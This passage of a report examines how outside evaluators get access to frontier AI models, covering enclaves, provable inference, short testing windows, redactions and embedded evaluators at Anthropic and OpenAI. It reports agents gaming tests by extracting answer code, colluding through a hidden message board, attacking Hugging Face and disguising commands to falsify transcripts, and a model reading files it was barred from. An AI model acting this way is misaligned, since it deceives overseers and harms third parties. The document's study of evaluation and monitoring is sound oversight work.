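2. A server starts up, and a security chip computes a fingerprint of the software at each stage. Any change to the software would change the fingerprint.
3. The server sends a signed record of the fingerprints to both sides, who compare it with the values they expect.
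4. If everything matches, the developer releases the key that decrypts the weights, and the evaluator releases the key that decrypts the questions.
5. The program runs the test inside the enclave.
6. The scores come out, and the enclave erases the decrypted weights and questions.

Anthropic has worked on the central part of this process with the security firm Pattern Labs. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes servers that must prove they are trustworthy before reading encrypted data. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a chip measures each stage of the server's start-up, and a separate key server releases the keys only if the measurements match. Anthropic designed the scheme to protect its weights and its customers' data. An evaluation would also need an agreement on what its program may output, because the program could otherwise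 print the weights.

The technology is at an early stage. Anthropic called the design "just a sketch of our research" when publishing it in June 2025. noze notes that Nvidia's guarantee for the H100's protected mode doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks, so a determined person with access to the machine might still get in. A large model also has to run on many processors, and the protection must extend to the connections between them.

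Enclaves suit fixed tests better than open-ended investigation. Evaluators who know all the questions in advance can write the program and wait for the scores, but to find an unknown fault they have to read the model's answers and decide what to try next. The two sides could agree to release the answers from the enclave as well, but the developer would then want to know who was reading them. The enclave also can't verify that the developer supplied the right model. If the company loads a safer version than the one it sells, the test will still run normally, but the scores will be misleading.

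### White-box access at a distance

Remote interfaces, the "de facto white-box access" that Casper and colleagues proposed, allow more exploration. The evaluator sends instructions to record or change the activations at a certain layer, calculate a gradient, or fine-tune a temporary copy of the model, and the developer's software returns the results. The National Deep Inference Fabric works similarly with open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

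A developer doesn't have to offer all of these functions at once. An interface that returned the activations of one late layer and let evaluators control the exact text entering the model would provide much of what helped in the lie-detection experiments and in *AuditBench*. The developer would also have less to secure than with full white-box access.

Even a limited interface can leak information about the model. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers worked out part of a commercial language model by querying it. Developers can limit the number of requests, log them and block suspicious combinations. But each restriction rules out some legitimate research, and an evaluator who has to explain every unusual request to the developer is no longer working independently.

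When an evaluator uses a remote interface, the developer can also see which hypotheses are being tested, because the logs that protect the weights also record the tests. The two sides can prevent this by agreeing to give the logs to someone else. If the evaluator downloads the model instead, nobody at the company can see the tests.

### Proving which model produced an answer

Neither an enclave nor a remote interface stops a developer from giving evaluators one model and customers another. A proof of inference can help. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), written with researchers from several universities and companies, presents a prototype called FlashProve. The company running the model first publishes a fingerprint of its weights. With each answer, it sends a mathematical proof that the answer came from the fingerprinted weights. The recipient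 can check the proof without seeing the weights, and the proof reveals nothing about them.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports how it performed on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion parameters:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed of producing proofs on one H100 | About 110 tokens per second |
| Processor time compared with running the model normally | 70 to 95 times as much |
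| Size of the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | About 19 megabytes |
| Time to check a proof on an ordinary computer | About 17 seconds |
| Time the only earlier proof of this model took | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |

Proving every answer a company gives to the public would take far too much extra computation, but the amount needed for an evaluation is manageable. At these speeds, one H100 would need a little over ten hours to produce proofs for 4,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each. The evaluator would receive 76 gigabytes of proofs and need about 19 hours to check them one after another on a single computer. A larger model would probably take longer.

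Constantin lists evaluators among the likely users, because they could confirm that they were testing the model that customers get. They would record the fingerprint during the evaluation and compare it with the one attached to answers from the public product. Outsiders now have to take a company's word that its model hasn't changed, but they would see the fingerprint change if the company updated the model the week after a good report.

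A proof of inference doesn't establish that the model is safe or that the test was a good one. It also doesn't cover any model for which the company hasn't published a fingerprint, including the ones it uses only internally. A proof about the weights doesn't by itself show which filters or other safeguards were running around them, so an evaluator could confirm that customers get the same model and still not know whether they get the same protections.

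Anthropic describes FlashProve as intermediate progress. The system's code is open source. Because Claude helped write it, the team verified the main security guarantees in Lean, a proof-checking language. Llama 4 Maverick is a good test of speed, but because its weights are public, the test doesn't show whether a company would use FlashProve on a model it wanted to keep secret.

### Who pays and who can end access

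The two routes distribute costs and control differently, and so do the arrangements within each route.

| Arrangement | Who pays for the machines | Who maintains the system | Who can end access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights on the evaluator's own machines | Evaluator | Evaluator | Nobody outside |
| Downloaded weights on rented machines | Evaluator, by the hour | Evaluator and cloud company | Cloud company, but the evaluator can move the weights elsewhere |
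| Open-weight model through an inference provider | Evaluator, by the token | Provider | Provider, but others may offer the same model |
| Open-weight model at a shared facility | Mostly public funders | Facility | Facility or its funders |
| Closed model through a remote interface | Mainly the developer | Developer | Developer |
| Closed model in a secure enclave | Whoever agrees to | Host, with code that both sides approve | Either side, by withholding its key |

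With open weights, the evaluator pays most of the cost. A government institute can afford $36,000 for a month of machine time, but that could be a large part of a small charity's annual budget. Under a negotiated agreement, the developer usually pays for the hardware, and a company that hosts embedded evaluators may also supply their offices and devices. Poorer evaluators can therefore do more advanced work if a developer chooses them, but they come to depend on that developer.

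Proofs of inference raise the same issue, since only the company running the model can produce them. The company has little reason to spend 70 times the usual processor time unless customers or regulators insist. An evaluator could offer to pay for the extra processing, which for a few thousand requests would cost little compared with the staff time for an audit.

Control over access is harder to share. For security, the developer should be able to cut off an evaluator immediately, since Hurel and colleagues list accounts that stay open after a project ends as a risk. But this power also lets a company stop an evaluation that is going badly for it. When OpenAI revoked Agarwal's key, it could not stop the tests of K3 itself, because Together was running that model from published weights. An evaluator of a closed model has no other provider, so the contract would have to specify when the developer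 may suspend access and how quickly it must explain why.

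## Surveys of published records: how much time and access developers have granted

Developers rarely publish their contracts with outside evaluators, so most of what the public knows about negotiated access comes from evaluators' reports and from system cards, the technical reports that developers publish with new models. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the information in these documents about testing time for models from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026). An AI model did the initial research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so the list may still contain errors.

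The table combines that list with OpenAI's and METR's accounts of GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. A dash means the entry's source doesn't give that information.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Time with the model | Version supplied | Safeguards off? | Reasoning visible? | Who approved publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Several groups | "A number of weeks" | February checkpoint | Yes | — | — |
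| o1-mini and o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 12 days and 6 days | — | — | — | — |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | — | — | — | — |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | — | — | — |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | — | — | — | — |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Checkpoint received July 10 | — | In some tests | OpenAI |
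| GPT-5, August 2025 | SecureBio | — | Versions dated July 13 and July 26 | Yes, in the later version | — | — |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | A week or less | Early snapshot | — | — | — |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Early and final checkpoints | — | In some tests | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | — | — | — | — |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | — | — | — | — |
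| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | — | — | — | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | — | — | — | — |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints | — | — | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | — | Final checkpoint | Yes, in a separate version | Yes | OpenAI |

GPT-5 is the only model in the table whose dates allow for the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations. METR received its first checkpoint 20 business days before the release on August 7, 2025. But METR shared preliminary results on August 1, and miclchen notes that METR's access may have ended before the launch. OpenAI had individual experts test GPT-4o over about ten weeks before its release in May 2024, but this was the length of the whole programme, not the time each expert had.

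Access windows have not grown steadily longer. The shortest in the table was in 2026, when AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Access has deepened more clearly, at least in METR's work with OpenAI. For GPT-4.5, METR had an earlier checkpoint for a week. Sixteen months later, METR (2026) tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and could read its raw chain of thought. METR also had a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. It did not publish how long it had access.

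### Where the dates disagree

The figures are inexact and sometimes inconsistent. According to miclchen, OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini lists 15 days for METR's work, while METR's own report lists three weeks. One figure may count days of access and the other the whole project. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* puts the outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at less than a week in a footnote and at one week in the main text. AISI received its snapshot on September 22, 2025, seven days before the launch, so it could have had at most a week. Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice".

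METR published an unusually detailed log of its two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

- **November 4:** METR received an early checkpoint.
- **November 5:** METR gained access to that checkpoint's reasoning and sent OpenAI a list of questions about the model and the company.
- **November 7:** METR received a second checkpoint.
- **November 10:** OpenAI answered the most critical questions.
- **November 11:** OpenAI told METR to treat the second checkpoint as final.
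- **November 12:** OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests.
- **November 14:** METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR therefore had two days between the warning and its first draft. After the warning, it collected all the results in the published report except those it labels as coming from an early checkpoint. Someone who read only that the evaluation "took place over two weeks" would greatly overestimate how long METR spent testing the final model.

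### What a few days rule out

Evaluators with little time mostly have to run tests they already have. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch and a second one two days later. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment. According to *Expanding External Access*, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones, build the software a model needs to carry out long tasks, or repeat tests that went wrong.

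Failed runs need checking because the test may be at fault. METR checked many of an early Codex-Max checkpoint's failures by hand and identified seven problematic tasks. Some tasks in its suite gave ambiguous instructions or assumed tools the model didn't have. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Leaving out the seven tasks raised the final model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR judged that this did not change its conclusions and expected that removing other faulty tasks would raise the figure somewhat further.

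Other checks on Codex-Max were also incomplete. METR examined the model's reasoning in 81 runs and hoped to cover all its main runs in future evaluations. METR also tested the model with OpenAI's own coding software, in case that improved its performance, but for technical reasons couldn't use exactly the same set of tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to measure because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. It relied partly on test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.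 With more time, METR might have written tasks that are harder to cheat on, though it doesn't blame the length of the window.

Even access that begins three weeks before release can come too late. In its account of the GPT-5 tests, OpenAI reports METR's view that if the tests had revealed serious risks, the best time to act would already have passed, because internal use and theft of the weights carry the same risks.

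Longer windows have drawbacks for evaluators as well as developers. *Expanding External Access* points out that a model may change significantly during the 20 business days before its release, so evaluators could spend a month testing an outdated version. A developer can reduce this problem by giving evaluators early checkpoints to build and debug their tests, then reserving several days for testing the final version.

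### What evaluators take on trust

Developers can make up for some of the missing time by answering questions. METR asked OpenAI for assurances about both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI said, among other things, that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, had not directly trained the models to hide their reasoning, and knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers about GPT-5 made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

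This kind of information is valuable because evaluators can't easily test whether a model has learned to hide an ability. But METR did not verify the assurances on Codex-Max, and it published only a summary of them. It also relied on confidential information from OpenAI to support the upper limit in its forecast of how capable OpenAI's models might become over the following six months, so readers can't fully check the forecast, even now that the model is public.

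As with gpt-oss, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its reports on Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI's communications and legal staff would check only for confidential material, and it says their review did not change its conclusions or tone. METR can freely publish anything that depends only on public information. METR's Lucas Sato listed what was removed from the GPT-5 report: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the preliminary results.

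These redactions seem modest, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR tells readers not to treat its evaluations as robust formal oversight.

### From rare to regular access

In 2024, critics complained that the leading companies were barely using outside evaluators. METR had tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model in 2023, but it seemed to have had no special access over the following year. Companies invited individual experts to probe their models, often for about ten hours each, but the critics did not consider this a substitute for evaluation by an organisation that had spent thousands of hours developing its tests.

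Governments also had trouble getting access. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a review supported by the Mozilla Foundation, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had released new models without first giving AISI access. Developers were reportedly worried about setting a precedent for other countries, and they wanted to know how AISI would run its tests and how long these would take. By August 2024, Google and Anthropic had allowed some testing before full release.

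METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on its own evaluations up to September 2026, 12 of them produced in partnership with developers. The first appeared in March 2023 and the next in August 2024. Six of the partnership reports date from 2025 and two from 2026, when METR also began working inside some companies. Partnership doesn't guarantee early access or early results, however. METR's report on GPT-4o came out nearly three months after the model.

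The three reports without company involvement all concern open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen, while METR conducted all its evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in partnership with those companies. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to, and free use of, their models.

The 2024 criticism therefore no longer applies to a small group of evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic now regularly give outside evaluators access before major releases, sometimes including the model's reasoning or versions without safeguards. But the evaluators often have only about a week, and the same few organisations appear repeatedly.

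### Programmes for other researchers

Most researchers outside that group have had to apply to the companies' general access programmes. In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen reviewed these programmes at six developers of closed models: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection. Their main finding was that the developers acted as gatekeepers. Applicants had to describe themselves and their projects. This is a reasonable way to screen people, but it also lets a company favour research that suits its interests.

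The selection criteria were often unclear. OpenAI and Cohere listed the topics that interested them most, which may have influenced what researchers proposed. OpenAI acknowledged that its testers for GPT-4 were disproportionately English-speaking academics from the United States, Canada and Britain, and later recruited more widely. Harrington and Vermeulen also cite earlier research that found a "strong impression" among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped them be selected.

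Cost was another barrier, because automated tests can require thousands of queries. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection offered some researchers free or discounted use of their models. Anthropic reviewed applications about every four weeks, and OpenAI every four to six weeks. Researchers in the United States could also apply to a public programme, the National AI Research Resource pilot, to which OpenAI gave $1.25 million in credits for work on safety, evaluation and social effects. Anthropic also donated credits, but not for research on model safety.

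These programmes mostly provided ordinary API access at a lower price. Researchers often couldn't examine the filters or use a version without safety training, and none of the leading developers shared their training data. Some offered no stable version of a model, which made experiments hard to repeat.

OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, which removes much of the cost for the organisations it selects. But its published account of their work does not explain how another group could apply or why OpenAI might reject it, so the complaint about selection still stands.

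Civil society groups are especially hard to find in the records. Google said that the testers of Gemini 1.5 Pro included civil society, academic and commercial organisations, but did not name them. The evaluators that developers named in 2025 and 2026 include nonprofits such as METR and SecureBio, but these specialise in catastrophic risks. None of the evaluators in the table is a consumer group, a children's charity or a human rights organisation. The Youth AI Safety Institute used ordinary accounts to test ChatGPT for Teens.

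Formal definitions can also keep such groups out. Harrington and Vermeulen point out that EU law often defines a researcher as a member of a research organisation. An organisation that also campaigns may not qualify, even though campaigning groups do much of the research on AI's social effects.

### Testing without an agreement

The terms of service for ordinary customers typically forbid using a closed model to produce harmful content, which many safety tests try to make it do. Automated monitoring can also fail to distinguish a researcher looking for a weakness from a criminal exploiting it.

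Harrington and Vermeulen report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts belonging to public-interest researchers, although suspensions seemed fairly rare. Midjourney closed several paid accounts, without refunds, after researchers used them to test whether its image generator would reproduce copyrighted material. OpenAI let suspended users appeal, but few other developers had an adequate appeals process. Agarwal's experience in 2026, when OpenAI revoked an API key in the middle of an audit, shows that researchers still risk losing access.

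Developers can keep bans and request limits from hindering outside testers when they want to. For a public testing event at the DEF CON security conference in 2023, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere supplied models through interfaces that were designed not to ban people for inappropriate prompts and that allowed far more requests than usual. To limit misuse, the organisers had participants work on secure laptops and set up a process for reporting findings.

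Some researchers also fear being sued or prosecuted under anti-hacking laws. Harrington and Vermeulen think someone who gets forbidden content out of a model through an ordinary account has arguably only broken the terms of service. But the law is unclear enough to discourage testing, so they and others have proposed safe harbours for good-faith research.

Testers who keep their accounts may still be unable to test a model properly. In 2026, several independent organisations reported that they couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's filters screened every prompt, and the system either refused flagged prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Even professional testers could not easily tell which model was answering.

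Anthropic also required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, so some evaluators withheld their private test questions. A negotiated agreement doesn't always solve this problem. OpenAI let METR see Codex-Max's reasoning through a service without zero data retention, so METR could not see the reasoning and also have that privacy protection for its tasks.

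### Refusals and failed negotiations

Published access windows are a biased sample, because miclchen could include only models for which someone had disclosed a date or duration. The direction of the bias is uncertain, since developers have reason to publicise generous windows and evaluators have reason to mention short ones when explaining the limits of their results.

Even completed tests can have little public documentation. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes six tests by Apollo Research in an appendix, but not when Apollo ran them or how long it had. Anthropic reported that METR's testing of Mythos 5 supported Anthropic's conclusion about the model's ability to automate AI research, but METR's list of evaluation reports has no entry for that model.

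Refusals are even harder to count. One became public in September 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Similar American organisations did get access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. National restrictions don't fully explain the decision, because Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected American organisations but still let AISI test it, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes. Anthropic had recently paused some outside cyber evaluations after a security failure, which may have contributed to the decision.

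Anthropic disclosed that an outside tester, which it called only "a partner", had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Without the newspaper report, a reader could have learned that outsiders had tested the model without knowing that AISI was not among them.

Evaluators who want access to future models have a reason not to complain about the access they were given before. Some may also be barred by contract from complaining. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published list "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" as confidential information, so an assessor who found the terms too restrictive would need OpenAI's permission to disclose them.

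## Case reports: evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In most of the cases above, evaluators received a nearly finished model shortly before its launch. By September 2026, some evaluators were arguing that such tests miss serious risks even when done well. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on September 29, gives three reasons.

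One is timing, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the most severe risks could arise then. For example, a model with aims its developers didn't intend might get itself running outside their control or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo also argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, including how staff respond to worrying behaviour. The remaining problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 ran into this too.

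Apollo proposes putting evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. It had an interest in this conclusion, because it had been preparing to do this kind of work itself and announced a pilot with OpenAI seven weeks after the proposal. But METR had already reached a similar view, arguing in January 2025 that testing before public release is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk.

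When evaluators work inside a company, someone has to decide which systems they can use, how long they stay, which employees they can talk to, and what the company can delete from their report. These questions barely come up in a one-week test. Charnock and colleagues proposed continuous, employee-level access, with the company granting evaluators' requests by default. Anthropic and OpenAI have since made arrangements that come close to this proposal in some respects and fall well short in others.

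### Six days at OpenAI

The incident Apollo had in mind took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents using several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some had accidentally received impossible tasks, and while looking for a way to cheat, they discovered they could leave messages for other agents in a shared internal system.

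Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked.

These details come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and they support Apollo's argument fairly well. METR published its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, less than two weeks before the agents began exchanging messages. It had already found that the model cheated unusually often, but testing one model at a time could hardly have shown what hundreds of agents would do together once OpenAI's own systems allowed them to communicate.

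The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. OpenAI originally invited them for two days, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. It invited them back for August 5 and 6 to clear up questions about how it had put the data together, and again for August 15 and 16, when it gave them a more complete set of transcripts.

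The return visits let the investigators correct a mistake. They had taken the word "PHASEONE", which kept appearing in the messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of an agent organising much of the activity. METR believes the broader data greatly strengthened its report, which it published on August 26, four weeks after the first visit began.

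OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including the order of events, how the agents worked together, and why agents joined an attack they recognised as outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI limited the period under investigation to June 26 through July 13. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's internal investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims.

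The scope was therefore better suited to studying the agents than the company. Apollo's second argument was that risk depends heavily on procedures, but the investigators had no mandate to judge how well OpenAI had responded or whether its remedies would work.

Even within the agreed scope, the three investigators had more evidence than they could read. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The transcripts weren't fully trustworthy either, because the agents being investigated had looked for ways to falsify them. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale.

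METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and it estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so they paraphrased some of the others. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

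### Testing the monitors

The Hugging Face investigation started with a known incident, but evaluators inside a company can also look for weaknesses before anything goes wrong. METR had begun doing this in the spring.

From February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* includes a similar assurance about redactions that covers all four companies.

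Two other exercises tested the systems meant to catch misbehaving agents. In March, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee also found new vulnerabilities.

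This is the most direct evidence so far that evaluators inside a company can find faults in its procedures. The weaknesses were in the company's monitoring, so nobody could have found them by downloading a model or querying it through an API. The exercises also show that one or two outsiders can produce useful results in less than a month if the question is narrow enough. There was no comparison group, so we don't know how many of the vulnerabilities the companies' own staff would have found with another three weeks.

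### METR at Anthropic

In September, in an essay on slowing AI development, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that each leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors, in a pledge quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026).

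Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated October 15, announced that a team from METR had started receiving this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic gave them company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic compared the team to the examiners who work full time inside large banks.

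Security is a practical reason for using the company's equipment. In August, METR had disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and attackers later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case, but a company would probably have considered these incidents when deciding where to let outsiders read its secrets.

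Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything that bears on them. Some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as how Anthropic trains its models and how much computing power it uses, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show this material to evaluators, who then tell the public what they concluded and share what evidence they can. Anthropic also hopes evaluators will come to understand its systems as well as its own staff do.

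Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require what it describes as narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Its evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

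Since October 2025, METR had already published three reviews of Anthropic's own reports on the risks of its models. A fourth came out on October 20, five days after the announcement, so METR must have done much of the work beforehand.

### The assessments of November 5

On November 5, METR published two documents on how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The speedup matters for safety because a company whose models do much of the work of building their successors might improve its models faster than anyone can check them.

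Anthropic supplied a private version of its August risk report and extensive other non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

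Anthropic can't have wanted this conclusion, and METR published it anyway, which is some evidence that the promise not to veto reports is real. By November 18, NPR was reporting that METR's findings had raised concern about how close the leading companies were to having AI build better AI on its own, and that some people were calling for new rules.

The companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of the arrangement. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it removed the material because it was confidential and could help competitors develop AI faster.

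This seems to conflict with the promise of narrow redactions, at least as an ordinary reader would understand it. Anthropic may have removed only information that would help competitors, but the redactions still covered a lot, because evidence about how quickly AI speeds up a company's research is likely to reveal how that company does its research. The same rule might remove very little from a report on a security incident. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, but the published report still contains a detailed account of what the agents did.

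METR's agreement let it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings relied significantly on the redacted material. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR says this table and the descriptions in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, though it found some of the redacted material difficult to describe without revealing it.

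Readers can see from a list of missing evidence how much they are taking on trust, but they can't use it to check the reasoning. This matters especially here because METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Other experts might have interpreted the same evidence differently, but they can't do that from a summary.

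Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had warned about this problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. The good scores a company reports on alignment tests may simply mean that training taught the model to do well on them. Cotra concludes that safety standards can't develop if they rely on judgements whose basis outsiders can't see.

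EconoTimes reported that when Anthropic announced the arrangement, Irene Solaiman said the evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests matter alongside access. Six METR employees had excellent access to Anthropic, but nobody outside the company can repeat what they did. In this respect, a modest test of an open-weight model is better evidence than a much deeper assessment of a closed company, provided the modest test can answer the question.

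### OpenAI's four pilots

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the company would match Anthropic's pledge. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

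On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that investigates model behaviour; Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools; and METR. The table summarises what each will examine.

| Assessor | Question | Main access | What the public will see |
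|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour? | A few models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, with their raw reasoning; selected internal tests and transcripts | One report, covering released models only and subject to redaction |
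| METR | What misbehaviour occurred during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independently published findings, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire | What do the model's internals reveal about problems during training? | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own software | Selected findings as the work proceeds |

OpenAI's protocols for the programme also cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, and a cooling-off period. OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication and remove confidential material.

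### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Its subject is subversion, meaning a model's attempts to get around the methods its developers use to align or control it or its successors. The team will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
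- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

These claims are close to what Apollo had wanted to test in September. Three of them concern the training process or OpenAI's internal systems, which a test of the final version would largely miss. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to prevent scheming, and they had shown that as reinforcement learning goes on, models increasingly favour satisfying an automated grader over following users' instructions. This experience should improve the assessment, but Apollo will be judging a training process it has helped OpenAI study.

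The publication terms are more detailed than those of most earlier agreements. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and list questions it couldn't assess.

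Under a separate rule for conversations, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against careless remarks and misunderstandings. An employee can still alert Apollo to an embarrassing problem, but can't be its only published source.

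### Transluce's restrictions

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce staff will have six weeks of access, starting in early December 2026, and will work on site. They will examine the tests that OpenAI runs on its models after their main training. OpenAI will also let them read many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, along with documents from its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. They can also run some of their own tests.

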